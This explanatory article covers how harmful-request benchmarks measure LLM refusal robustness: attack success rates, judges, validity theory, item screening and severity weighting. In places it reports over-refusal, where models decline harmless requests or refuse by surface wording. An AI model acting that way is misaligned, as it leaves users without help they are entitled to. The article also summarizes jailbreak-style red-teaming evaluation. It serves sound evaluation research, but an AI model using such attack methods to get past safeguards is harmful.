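# Measuring refusal robustness with a short list of harmful requests

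## What short lists of harmful requests are and how their scores are used

Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decline certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or with making a weapon. To test this, developers and outside researchers commonly run a model on a fixed, curated set of harmful requests and report one percentage. Such a set is called a request list, and each request on it is an item. A typical list has between 50 and 500 items. People hope to learn from the percentage how robust the model's refusals are. Refusal robustness means how consistently a model declines harmful requests across topics, wordings and repeated tries, including when someone deliberately presses it to comply.

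Schools and licensing bodies have long had the same problem of judging a broad attribute from a small sample of questions. Psychometrics, the field that developed around this problem, offers methods for checking what a test score measures and how much to trust it. In 2026 several research groups began applying those methods to lists of harmful requests, with results that are hard to reconcile.

### One evaluation run

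Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, set out an evaluation run in three steps, and the outline fits most other lists. The evaluator starts by turning each item into one or more test cases. In the plainest run the test case is the item itself, sent word for word; in an adversarial run, an attack method first rewrites the item to make compliance more likely. The evaluator then sends each test case to the model and records the response. Finally a judge, which may be a person, a simple program or another language model, decides whether the response counts as compliance. The attack success rate for one requested behavior is the average of those decisions:

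$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f(x_i),\, y)$$

Here *y* is the behavior, the *x*ᵢ are the *N* test cases written to elicit it, *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's response, and *c* is the judge's mark, 1 for compliance and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate for the whole list is the average over its items. The refusal rate is the share of items on which the judge marks the response safe. With one test case per item and a yes-or-no judge, the two rates add up to 100%, so a model that complies with 32 of 400 items has an attack success rate of 8% and a refusal rate of 92%.

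Other scoring rules lack that symmetry. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a judge that gives 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for an ambiguous response and 0 for detailed help, and its refusal rate counts only the 1s. An evasive answer scored 0.5 therefore lowers a model's refusal rate even though the model has not helped.

A score depends a good deal on settings that the final percentage doesn't show. Mazeika and colleagues found that, under the keyword-matching judges of earlier studies, the permitted response length alone could change the attack success rate by up to 30%, so they fixed the length. Two results can also both be called HarmBench scores even though they come from different tests. *HELM Safety* (2024), a leaderboard from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, includes HarmBench's 400 text items. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* entry,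 HELM sends each item to the model directly and uses its own judge, whereas the original evaluation wrapped the items in 16 attack methods and used a different judge.

The refusal rate also depends on what the evaluator counts as part of the model. Commercial providers often add filters, so a request can be stopped by an input filter, the model's own written refusal or an output filter. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates these layers. Of 191 HarmBench requests sent to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the provider's input filter stopped 34.6%, and the model itself declined another 59.7% in writing. Counting both layers gives a refusal rate of about 94%, while counting only the model's written refusals gives about 60%.

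### The main lists

AdvBench is the oldest of the lists that researchers still commonly use. According to the systematic review *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), its creators wrote 520 short instructions for a study of automated attacks without sorting them into formal categories, and later researchers adopted the set as a general test of refusal. *SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) has 100 blunt requests in five areas of severe harm and is meant as a quick first check. HarmBench is broader. Its 400 items include direct requests, requests that come with a passage of context, and requests for copyrighted text, and a further 110 items involve images.

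*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. The harmless requests test for over-refusal, which is declining a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has ten requests for each of 44 topics, so that it covers them equally. *AIR-Bench 2024* is more than ten times the size of the others, and Zeng and colleagues drew its categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies.

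| List | Year | Harmful items | Harm categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2023 | 520 | no formal categories |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 2023 | 100 | 5 |
| HarmBench (text) | 2024 | 400 | 7 |
| JailbreakBench | 2024 | 100 | 10 |
| SORRY-Bench | 2024 | 440 | 44 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 2024 | 5,694 | 314 |

Some of the six lists overlap. Chao and colleagues took 18% of JailbreakBench's harmful requests from AdvBench and another 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, so a model that does well on one of these lists has already been tested on part of another.

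All six date from 2023 or 2024, several generations of models ago, but researchers still use them. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) used AdvBench and HarmBench to evaluate safety training. *ALTSTEER* (2026) used AdvBench and JailbreakBench to test a new way of steering models toward safe responses. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a study of refusal in several languages, took its 300 harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench. HELM's version 1.17.0 has results for 81 models on SimpleSafetyTests, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* entry, and for the same number on HarmBench. Habit may be part of the reason these lists are still used. Stanford CRFM cites a count by Röttger and colleagues, who found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 but only 12 in use on leading models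 as of March 2024.

### Terms from test theory

Three terms from test theory help describe what can go right or wrong with these lists, and a driving test illustrates them. An item is one thing the examiner marks, such as a turn across traffic. The construct is the attribute the score is supposed to measure, here the ability to drive safely. The domain is everything the test stands for, which is all the driving the licence will permit, including at night, in rain and on motorways. An examiner cannot observe all of that in forty minutes, so the test samples from it.

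The reliability of a driving test is how consistently the same learner would get the same result with another examiner, on another route or day. Its validity is how far the evidence supports what people conclude from the result and do with it, such as letting someone who passes drive alone. A test that covered only parking could be very reliable but still be poor evidence of how well someone drives on motorways.

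For a list of harmful requests, the construct is refusal robustness and the domain is the full population of requests that the list represents. Reliability concerns how much the score would change if the evaluator drew different requests, used a different judge, or sampled the model's responses again, since a model can respond differently to the same request. Validity depends on how the score is interpreted, so the same percentage can be good evidence for a modest conclusion but not for an ambitious one.

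*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a deliberately absurd example of precision without validity, in which a response counts as undesirable whenever it contains the word "hibiscus". Any two judges would apply this rule identically, but the resulting score would have no bearing on safety. A larger sample would not help, because it reduces only chance variation.

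Psychometricians disagree about how much validity requires. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, use a strict definition, under which a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. The broader definition above requires less and suits cases where people use the same score for several purposes.

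### Three uses of a score

The most visible use of these scores is ranking. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) compares AI companies by their models' HELM scores. On HarmBench, those scores range from 0.40 for xAI's Grok-4 to 0.98 for OpenAI's GPT-5. On SimpleSafetyTests, the same models all score between 0.92 and 1.00. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 items, so a gap of 0.02 equals about two requests.

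A ranking of models can still be valid when the judge is too lenient, provided it is equally lenient to every model. The ranking also requires a list that still separates the models, matching evaluation settings, and score differences larger than a new sample of items or responses would produce. Stewart and colleagues found that three of the four lists in HELM that could measure refusal no longer separate the models because almost every model passes almost every item, which test specialists call saturation.

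Developers also use scores to check whether a change made a model safer. Vidgen and colleagues ran 15 models on SimpleSafetyTests with and without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed ahead of the user's request) that told the model to be careful. With the prompt, unsafe responses fell from 25% to 16% on average. Results varied widely by model. Wizard-Mega's rate fell from 50% to 15%, while Dolly v2's rose slightly, from 69% to 73%.

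Claiming that a model has improved between two tests requires using the same items, settings and judge both times. It also requires checking that the model hasn't started declining more requests of every kind, a risk that Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge for their system prompt but did not test. The improvement may also be narrower than the list suggests. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to resist one class of automated attack. It became more resistant to every attack they tried, but less so to attacks unlike the one used in training. Testing only the class used in training would have overstated the general improvement.

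The most demanding use of the scores is to support a claim that a model is safe enough to release. According to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, the major laboratories compare a model's results on curated prompts with those of earlier versions or with set thresholds, then cite the outcome in safety reports and press releases as evidence that the model is fit to deploy. Ranking above other models or improving on a bad score does little to support this claim, because the model may still be unsafe. The claim needs evidence about how often harm would occur outside the test and how serious it would be.

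Kaur calculates how much evidence a perfect score on 520 requests, the size of AdvBench, can provide about a model's failure rate. The calculation compares the hypothesis that the model produces harmful responses at a given rate with the hypothesis that it does so at half that rate. If the higher rate is 1%, a run without a single failure shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about 14, which is substantial evidence. If the higher rate is 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3. A short list can therefore provide real assurance about common failures but almost none about rare ones. This limitation matters most where a single failure could be catastrophic.

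That arithmetic treats the requests as roughly independent trials. Kaur adds two conditions that no sample size can guarantee: the requests must resemble what the model will meet in use, and success on them must carry over to requests that are not on the list. Vidgen and colleagues write that a score of 0% unsafe on their own list indicates only that the test found no risks. The difficulty remains with much longer lists, such as AIR-Bench 2024. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) credits that benchmark with a firm grounding in regulation but criticizes it for not explaining how its results translate into risk after deployment.

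### A good ranking of something

If the only goal is to rank models, most of the items in a full list are redundant. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested how many items are needed to reproduce a full list's ranking. They picked the most informative requests using item response theory, a family of statistical models that predict each response from the tested model's overall tendency and the item's properties. For models kept out of the calibration, 17 of HarmBench's 400 items gave a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full list, where 1 would mean an identical order. Twenty items were enough for SimpleSafetyTests and six for AIR-Bench 2024.

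Stewart and colleagues concluded that the HarmBench ranking does not reflect a single tendency to refuse. They found several distinct dimensions in the responses of 81 models, so two models with equal scores may differ in what they refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published claims that one system is safer than another, or one attack stronger, are often based on comparing success rates that measure different things, or measure them badly.

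These results conflict less than they appear to, because Spagliardi and colleagues measured agreement with the full list's score. A subset that reproduces the full list's ranking also reproduces whatever mix of attributes went into it, and Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait. Seventeen requests may well be able to replace 400, but that would not show that the 400 measure refusal robustness.

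## Defining the domain and choosing requests that belong to it

Anyone building a request list should first decide what claim the score must support. A bank may want to claim that its new website chatbot will not help customers commit fraud, and a laboratory may want to claim in a safety report that its new model gives no real help with biological weapons. These claims call for different requests and different standards of failure, since a crude insult would matter to the bank but be irrelevant to the laboratory's claim.

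Developers often don't specify which risks their benchmarks cover. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, which reviews 210 benchmarks, reports that developers did so for only 34% of them. They grounded their definitions or measures in an established framework, regulation or social standard for only 38%.

### From a concept to a number

Chouldechova and colleagues set out the steps between a vague concept and a measured number, adapting a framework that political scientists use for disputed concepts such as democracy. The evaluator first defines precisely what the test should measure, a step called systematization. In operationalization, the evaluator turns that definition into an instrument, which here means a list of requests, a judge and settings for the model. In execution, the evaluator runs the instrument to produce the score. They argue that many studies go straight from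 a word like "safety" to the instrument. Readers then have to infer the definition from the list.

For refusal testing, a precise definition has three components: a success criterion, a goal distribution, and a set of conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues write from the attacker's side, so their success criterion specifies which of the model's responses count as undesirable. The goal distribution specifies the harmful requests of interest and the weight of each. The conditions cover the requester's resources, including any access to the model's internals, and how the evaluator has configured the model.

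These components fix the quantity that the score should estimate. In the simplest case, the evaluator sends each request unaltered and looks at one response, and the quantity is a probability:

$$\alpha = \Pr_{y \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,s(f(y),\,y) = 1\,\big]$$

Here *y* is a request from the goal distribution 𝒟, *f*(*y*) is the model's response under the stated conditions, and *s* equals 1 when the response truly meets the success criterion. The evaluator cannot observe this probability, so they estimate it with the attack success rate, using the listed requests in place of the distribution and the judge in place of the true criterion. The judge may score responses incorrectly, and the listed requests may misrepresent the distribution. Even a perfect judge would not correct the second error.

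Keeping the steps separate helps to show what a disagreement is about. A critic who thinks a list has too few fraud requests for its stated distribution is pointing to a measurement error, which the developer can correct by adding more. But if the critic thinks complying with certain requests does no harm, the dispute is about the definition, and more data would not resolve it.

The framework also explains when two scores are comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues use the analogy of a clinical trial that measures two-year survival for a new drug and three-year survival for the standard treatment. A higher survival rate for the new drug would not show that it is better. Similarly, attack success rates are not comparable if they refer to different distributions, conditions or rules for counting attempts, even if the evaluators calculated every number correctly.

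### A domain definition written out

HarmBench's 200 "standard" items are plain written requests that need no accompanying document. They make a convenient example because Mazeika and colleagues published their criteria in detail. The table fully defines the domain for those items when an evaluator sends them word for word. Most of the definition follows the HarmBench documentation, but the claim and the weights are additions, because Mazeika and colleagues built the list for many uses and did not specify an underlying distribution of requests.

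| Component | Definition |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model A declines direct requests for harmful help more often than model B |
| Requests included | Self-contained requests in English for acts that break laws or widely held norms and that most reasonable people would not want a public chatbot to perform. Topics are cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities and general harm |
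| Requests excluded | Requests that people commonly make for harmless reasons, requests for copyrighted text, and requests that depend on a document or image |
| Weights | Each distinct harmful act counts once, whatever its topic or wording |
| Success criterion | The response performs the act or clearly tries to. Warnings do not cancel compliance, and faulty code still counts. Vague or minimal answers do not count, nor does discussing the topic without performing the act |
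| Conditions | One message with no attack method applied; one response of up to 512 tokens (word fragments), with the model always choosing the likeliest next token; the provider's filters off where the evaluator can switch them off |

A definition this specific makes clear what a good score doesn't cover. It excludes conversations that build up to a harmful request over several messages, as well as requests in Spanish. Many evaluations also leave out multi-message conversations. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, 68% of benchmarks rely on single, isolated exchanges. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners of red teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Nineteen of them worked on single exchanges.

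The definition should also cover the kind of output a request asks for. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* describes unpublished results for 13 coding models. The models refused nearly all requests for explanations of malicious software but refused matching requests for working code much less often. The gap within a single model ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. AdvBench mixes the two kinds, with 129 of its 520 items asking for executable code, so a model's refusal rate on it partly reflects that proportion.

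### What three theories of validity require

Psychometricians disagree about what makes a list a valid test of a domain, even when the domain is well defined. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives the strictest account, which Stewart and colleagues apply to refusal lists. It requires that the attribute being measured exist and cause the differences in scores. A mercury thermometer meets this requirement because temperature exists and makes the mercury rise.

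On Borsboom and colleagues' account, a request list measures refusal robustness only if models have a tendency to decline harmful requests and differences in that tendency explain why some models score higher than others. Choosing suitable topics does little to establish this. The evaluator would need evidence about causes, for instance that training which strengthens the tendency raises scores on many different items, and that alarming vocabulary alone does not raise them. A model that refused any request containing the word "weapon" might score well on a list of blunt requests, but the list would not have measured that model's refusal robustness in Borsboom and colleagues' sense.

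Kane (2013) argues in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* that validity is a property of how people interpret and use scores. Anyone who proposes an interpretation or use should lay out the inferences that lead to it and then check the doubtful ones. The claim in the table needs evidence that the judge applies the success criterion correctly and that the 200 items represent the domain well enough for the difference between the models to hold on other requests. A laboratory that cites the same score to support a release also has to show how the domain relates to the requests the public will send, and how those requests bear on a decision about acceptable risk.

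Kane's approach lets an evaluator interpret the score as an estimate of average performance over a defined domain, without assuming that the score has a hidden cause. Most of the argument for that interpretation then depends on how well the items represent the domain.

In *Validity*, a 1987 report that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, Samuel Messick opposed dividing validity into separate types from which a tester could choose one. He wanted a single judgment of how well evidence and theory support both the inferences people draw from scores and the actions they base on them. Expert approval of the questions contributes to that judgment but is not enough on its own, because it doesn't cover how anyone responds to them.

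Messick's two general threats to validity apply to request lists. A list may leave out part of the construct, for example by containing no requests about fraud. Its scores may also vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, as when a model loses points for sensibly answering harmless items. Messick also considered the consequences of testing. If developers trained their models against a list and the models began to decline ordinary medical questions, he would have wanted to know whether a flaw in the list was responsible. Borsboom and colleagues would regard those consequences as a matter of how people use a test, separate from its validity.

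Kane's approach is the most practical of these for building a list because it ties the amount of evidence needed to a stated claim. Its weakness is that an average over a domain can be accurate even when the domain mixes unrelated requests. Such an average gives no reason to expect the same behavior outside the domain. To predict that behavior, one needs to know what causes the refusals, as Borsboom and colleagues require.

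### What a curated list can represent

The attack success rate is an unbiased estimate of α if the items are a random sample from the goal distribution and the judge is accurate. Curated lists are not random samples, though the choices behind them may be sensible. Nobody has a register of all harmful requests to sample from, so the creators of a list write or borrow items, then discard those that seem too mild or too ambiguous. One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that most of the items chosen for a project concerned illegal activities because fake news about celebrities seemed less severe. Another, building a set of requests about social stigmas, kept only those that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

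A larger list does not remove the bias that comes from leaving out some kinds of requests. Suppose that 90% of the requests in a domain are blunt and a model refuses 99% of those, while the other 10% have a plausible cover story and the model refuses only 60% of them. The model's refusal rate across the domain is 95.1%. A list of only blunt requests would give an estimate of about 99%, roughly four points too high, whether it had 100 items or 10,000.

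Some conclusions do not depend on random sampling. The score describes how the model behaved on the listed requests, and a single failure proves that the model can fail. An evaluator can also compare two models on those same requests. The evaluator might generalize to other requests that the same people would have written by the same procedure, but the usual margins of error then apply only approximately, and only to requests written that way. The evaluator can also argue about the direction of the bias. If the listed requests are easier to recognize as harmful than the ones people really send, the refusal rate in use is probably lower than the list suggests.

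Companies with access to their own traffic can sample requests from it instead. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from an anonymized sample of real ChatGPT use. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that when the goal distribution is real use, a higher failure rate for one type of harm than for another means that the system complies more often with that type of request in practice. Failure rates on curated requests can't be read this way, because the creators may have written easy requests for one topic and hard ones for another.

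Privacy limits who can collect real traffic, and a sample of 9,000 prompts would be unlikely to include a request that almost nobody sends, even if complying with it would be catastrophic. A curated list can include such requests deliberately, so it is better suited to a claim about severe but rare misuse than to a claim about how often a model fails in everyday use.

### Refusal as a contested target

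OpenAI no longer treats refusal as the main aim of its safety training. Its earlier models learned to classify requests as acceptable or unacceptable, then comply fully or refuse outright. Yuan and colleagues consider this brittle because it trains the model to focus on the user's apparent intent instead of the content of its own response. They give the example of o3, a model trained this way, which fully answered a neutrally worded request for hazardous technical information but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information.

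The alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, is to train for safe completions. The model answers harmless requests directly. When a topic is sensitive but not entirely off limits, it gives general guidance without operational detail. When even a partial answer would be unsafe, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests constructive alternatives. During the reinforcement learning stage, in which the model practices and receives scores for its responses, the reward is a product:

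$$r = h \times s$$

In this formula, *h* is a helpfulness score and *s* is a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A severe policy violation scores zero however helpful it is, and a curt refusal scores low however safe it is. OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behavior, which previously depended on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. It now depends on "meaningful facilitation", meaning whether the response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act.

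To compare the two methods, Yuan and colleagues trained matched models, one to give safe completions and one to refuse. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful applications, and about as safe on malicious ones. Among safe responses to malicious requests, its responses were more helpful by over a point on a four-point scale. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit acts, although Yuan and colleagues found its failures generally less severe. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of its responses safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse.

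These results come from the company that adopted the method, and most of the grading applied that company's own policy. The difficulty for request lists does not depend on the size of the improvement. If a model answers a question about car theft with a broad overview of well-known methods, which OpenAI's policy permits, an evaluator looking for refusals would mark the response as a failure, while one looking for harmful help could mark it as a pass. Switching a model from refusals to safe completions could therefore lower its score on one list and raise it on another.

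One solution is to count a model as declining whenever it withholds the harmful part of a request. This suits a refusal rate that counts every kind of safe response, and it works best for blunt requests, where little else remains. OpenAI's policy still calls for a refusal when a user announces an intention to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be general enough to share. For dual-use requests about biology or computer security, the evaluator has to decide in advance how much detail is too much, which usually takes specialist knowledge.

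### Screening the candidates

Once the domain is defined, the evaluator can collect candidate requests and remove those that fall outside it. Mazeika and colleagues took their topics from the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. They had GPT-4 condense the policies into one summary, which several of them used as a guide to write candidates by hand. Starting from published policies lets readers see where the topics came from, but companies revise their policies, so the evaluator should record which versions were in force.

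Borrowing from an earlier list is quicker and makes results easier to compare with published ones, but it also brings in the earlier creators' view of what is harmful. Ten of the 22 practitioners in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reused existing sets, and they seldom questioned the sets' definitions. One of them, though, removed all 100 of HarmBench's copyright items because the labels conflicted with the practitioner's own understanding of copyright violation.

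Some candidate requests sound dangerous but have common innocent uses. Security developers routinely write encryption software, for example, though it can also be a step in a crime. Mazeika and colleagues found requests like this throughout earlier evaluations. In several passes, they removed or rewrote candidates until it was very unlikely that most people would want a model to comply for a harmless reason. Without this step, a model can score higher by refusing requests it should answer. But the step also removes many of the dual-use requests on which Yuan and colleagues found refusal training weakest, so a good score on the remaining items is little evidence of how a model handles ambiguous ones.

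A language model adds less danger when anyone could find the same help with a search engine. One member of the HarmBench team took 20 random items from each of three sets and spent 10 minutes searching for them on Google. The search succeeded for 55% of the items from MaliciousInstruct, an earlier list of 100 requests, 50% of those from AdvBench, and none of HarmBench's contextual items, which give the model specific background material to work with.

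With 20 items per set, the difference between 55% and 50% is a single request, too small to be meaningful. The 0% rate is clearly lower than both, but it applies only to the contextual items, which make up 100 of HarmBench's 400 text requests. Mazeika and colleagues modeled the 200 standard items on existing sets, including AdvBench, and did not report a search for those items. They did not require every item to pass, since developers may also want their models to refuse requests that a search engine could satisfy.

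An evaluator who only uses requests where a language model offers more help than a search engine will probably get a different score. When Mazeika and colleagues sent items to models without any attack, the models complied on average with 46.2% of the contextual items, where a language model offered the most beyond what a search engine could, and 23.9% of the standard ones.

**Expert ratings.** So far the people who wrote the items have also been the ones approving them. Lawshe (1975), in *A Quantitative Approach to Content Validity*, proposed an independent check. Each member of a panel rates an item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary, and the evaluator calculates a content validity ratio:

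$$\mathrm{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

*N* is the number of panelists and *n*ₑ is the number who chose "essential". The ratio is 1 when all of them did, 0 when exactly half did and −1 when none did. For a request list, panelists could instead judge whether complying with each request would clearly meet the domain definition's success criterion.

The evaluator then needs a cutoff that items would rarely reach by chance. If ten panelists each voted by coin toss, eight or more would approve an item 5.5% of the time, and nine or more would approve it 1.1% of the time. Among 200 candidates, about eleven would pass by chance at the lower cutoff and about two at the higher one. Requiring nine approvals out of ten, a content validity ratio of 0.8, is therefore safer.

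Without such a check, a set of harmful requests can include harmless ones. To compare attack methods, Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories taken from company usage policies. Even without an attack, the models complied with between 31% and 52% of the requests, and the rate reached 80% to 94% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the requests to learn why and found that many in the adult-content category were harmless, such as a question about how adult websites charge their subscribers.

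They then compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one request would clearly have violated the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. A recurring fault was that requests asked whether the model could do something instead of asking it to do it. One request for campaign materials never mentioned politics, and Meta's Llama 3 interpreted it as a marketing request. Llama 3 refused the one request that was a clear violation.

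Chu and colleagues reported an attack success rate above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political activities. If the re-reading is right, we can learn little from that figure about whether the models broke the ban. The re-reading is one team's judgment, and some of it depends on fine distinctions, such as whether general advice "facilitates" a political campaign. An independent panel would show how widely others share that judgment.

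Panels of this kind seem to be rare. All 22 practitioners in the interview study had a background in computer science, and none reported working with experts from other fields specifically on red teaming. They still saw a need for such experts. One said that judging responses about poison gas takes a professional, and another, working abroad, was unsure whether requests about cannabis were harmful because the law there differed from the law at home. Fifteen of the 22 were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so the interviews may not reflect what large companies do internally.

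A panel should also report how far its members agree. Fleiss' kappa, a common statistic for several raters, equals 1 when they agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* examined 13 sets of malicious-code requests, including AdvBench and JailbreakBench, and found no such statistic for the refusal labels in any of them. Some creators relied on their own labels, while others used the origin of an item, an automated judge or a record of what happened when the code ran. JailbreakBench includes 300 human-labeled examples for checking its judge, but no kappa for individual requests. Without agreement statistics, readers cannot tell how much a score depends on one team's opinion, although their absence does not prove that experts would disagree.

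**Near-duplicates.** Two requests can differ in wording and still ask for the same act. Mazeika and colleagues compared AdvBench's 520 items by meaning, partly by hand and partly by computer, and counted 58 distinct behaviors, or about nine versions of each on average. Practitioners who used the set also noticed the repetition. One of them examined entries from BeaverTails, a much larger collection, and found that most of those entries restated the same harmful actions.

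Repetition gives some acts more influence on the score than others for no good reason. If a list contains 30 versions of one request and a single version of another, a weakness on the first counts 30 times as much. Near-duplicates also make the score look more precise than it is, especially when models respond to them similarly.

Rewordings can still be useful, because refusal robustness includes consistency across wordings. Mazeika and colleagues keep one version of each behavior on the list and leave rewording to the attack methods. An evaluator who includes several versions can average the results for each act before averaging across acts, so that every act has equal weight. The spread among the versions of an act shows how much the model's refusals depend on wording.

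## How the mix of harm categories changes the result

A category with many items has extra influence on the score, as near-duplicates do. If a list has 80 cybercrime items and 20 misinformation items, cybercrime counts four times as much as misinformation, even if nobody intended that weighting.

### The test blueprint

Developers of school and licensing exams set the mix before anyone writes an item. They use a test blueprint, a table that lists the content categories, the number of items in each and the weight of each in the final score. Otherwise the topics that are easiest to write about tend to fill the test. Here is an invented blueprint for the bank's claim about its chatbot and fraud.

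| Category | Items | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud and account takeover | 40 | 50% |
| Identity theft | 25 | 25% |
| Money laundering | 20 | 15% |
| Abuse of staff or other customers | 15 | 10% |

The number of items determines how precisely the bank can measure refusals in a category, while the weight determines how much the category affects the score. If *r*ₖ is the refusal rate in category *k* and *w*ₖ is its weight, the score is

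$$S = \sum_k w_k\, r_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

An evaluator who reports the percentage of items refused also uses this formula, with each weight equal to the category's share of the items. For the bank, that would reduce the weight of payment fraud from 50% to 40%. Setting weights separately lets the bank add items where it needs precision without changing what the score represents. A category that the blueprint omits has a weight of zero.

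Fixing the weights early also removes the temptation for a company to choose them after seeing the results by category, when it can often find a defensible mix that puts its own model first.

### How existing lists divide their items

JailbreakBench has the simplest allocation, with ten items in each of ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Chao and colleagues had to write more than half of the items to fill the categories evenly, because earlier lists had plenty of requests about malware but few about, for example, high-risk government decisions. Government decisions and tailored legal, medical or financial advice are two of the ten categories, so they make up a fifth of the JailbreakBench score, while HarmBench has no category for either.

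HarmBench's mix of categories reflects its creators' interests more closely. Mazeika and colleagues chose seven categories that roughly matched the main concerns about malicious use at the time, citing regulatory debates and lawsuits against AI companies. The categories range from 22 text items for general harm to 100 for copyright. Copyright therefore makes up 25% of an unweighted score, while harassment, with 25 items, makes up about 6%.

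AIR-Bench 2024 starts from much finer categories, with 314 risks grouped into 45 broader categories. Zeng and colleagues checked how well HarmBench and two other benchmarks covered those 45. For 21 of them, at most one of the three had any coverage. AIR-Bench fills these gaps with a very large set of items, but it still averages only about 18 per risk.

Xie and colleagues built SORRY-Bench's 44 categories by merging the categories of ten earlier datasets and splitting the vague ones. They used GPT-4 to sort the earlier items into the new categories, reviewed the items that did not fit by hand, and repeated the process until nothing needed changing. The number of items per category varied widely. Self-harm, for instance, had about a third as many as fraud.

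The imbalance also appears when nobody chooses the categories in advance. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) converted prompts from five open safety datasets into numbers that represent their meaning, then used an algorithm to group similar prompts. Six groups gave the clearest separation, with themes such as hate, self-harm, privacy and criminal planning. The datasets covered these groups unevenly, with GretelAI's prompts concentrated on privacy and WildGuardMix's on self-harm.

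The exact number of groups is uncertain. The separation score was 0.47 on a scale from −1 to 1, and a second method of choosing the number suggested five. Some of the grouping may also reflect length or style, because the median prompt is over 700 characters in both GretelAI and WildGuardMix, compared with 55 to 136 in the other three datasets. Bennion and colleagues analyzed only the text of the prompts, so they did not test whether the uneven coverage would change a ranking of models.

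### Weighting by severity, by frequency or equally

The case for weighting failures by severity comes from safety engineering, which defines risk by both the likelihood of a failure and the damage it would do. Writing an insult and helping with a biological weapon each count as one failure, but few people would consider them equal.

Severity is harder to quantify. Of the 210 benchmarks reviewed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, 36 distinguish levels of harm and only 14 justify the levels on principled grounds, such as earlier research or industry standards. Even a well-justified scale from 1 to 5 may not show whether a 4 is twice as bad as a 2 or a thousand times as bad.

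Extreme weights also make the result depend on fewer items. If an evaluator counted each of HarmBench's 56 items on chemical and biological weapons and drugs 100 times as heavily as each of the other 344, those 56 would carry 94% of the weight. A separate pass mark for the most serious category avoids this, much as a driving examiner fails a learner for one dangerous fault however good the rest of the drive was. A separate pass mark is probably better than any weighted average for supporting a claim that a model is safe enough to release.

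Frequency weights suit a claim about how often users will receive harmful help. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* proposes multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by the category's share of real requests:

$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

The review takes its prevalence figures from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Sexual content accounts for 5.93% of its requests, violence and extremism for 0.79%, hate and toxicity for 0.14%, and self-harm for 0.05%. If a score covered only these four categories and weighted them by prevalence, sexual content would have 86% of the weight and self-harm less than 1%. Few people would want a safety score in which self-harm counts for so little. The review cautions that WildChat's users may not be typical, and a bank's customers or a programming tool's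 users would send a different mix.

The same review combines frequency and severity in a trial benchmark on how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because the calculation used user shares of 59% for ChatGPT and 3% for Claude. The burden estimate could help a regulator set priorities, but it would be a poor way to rank the models because it depends heavily on market share.

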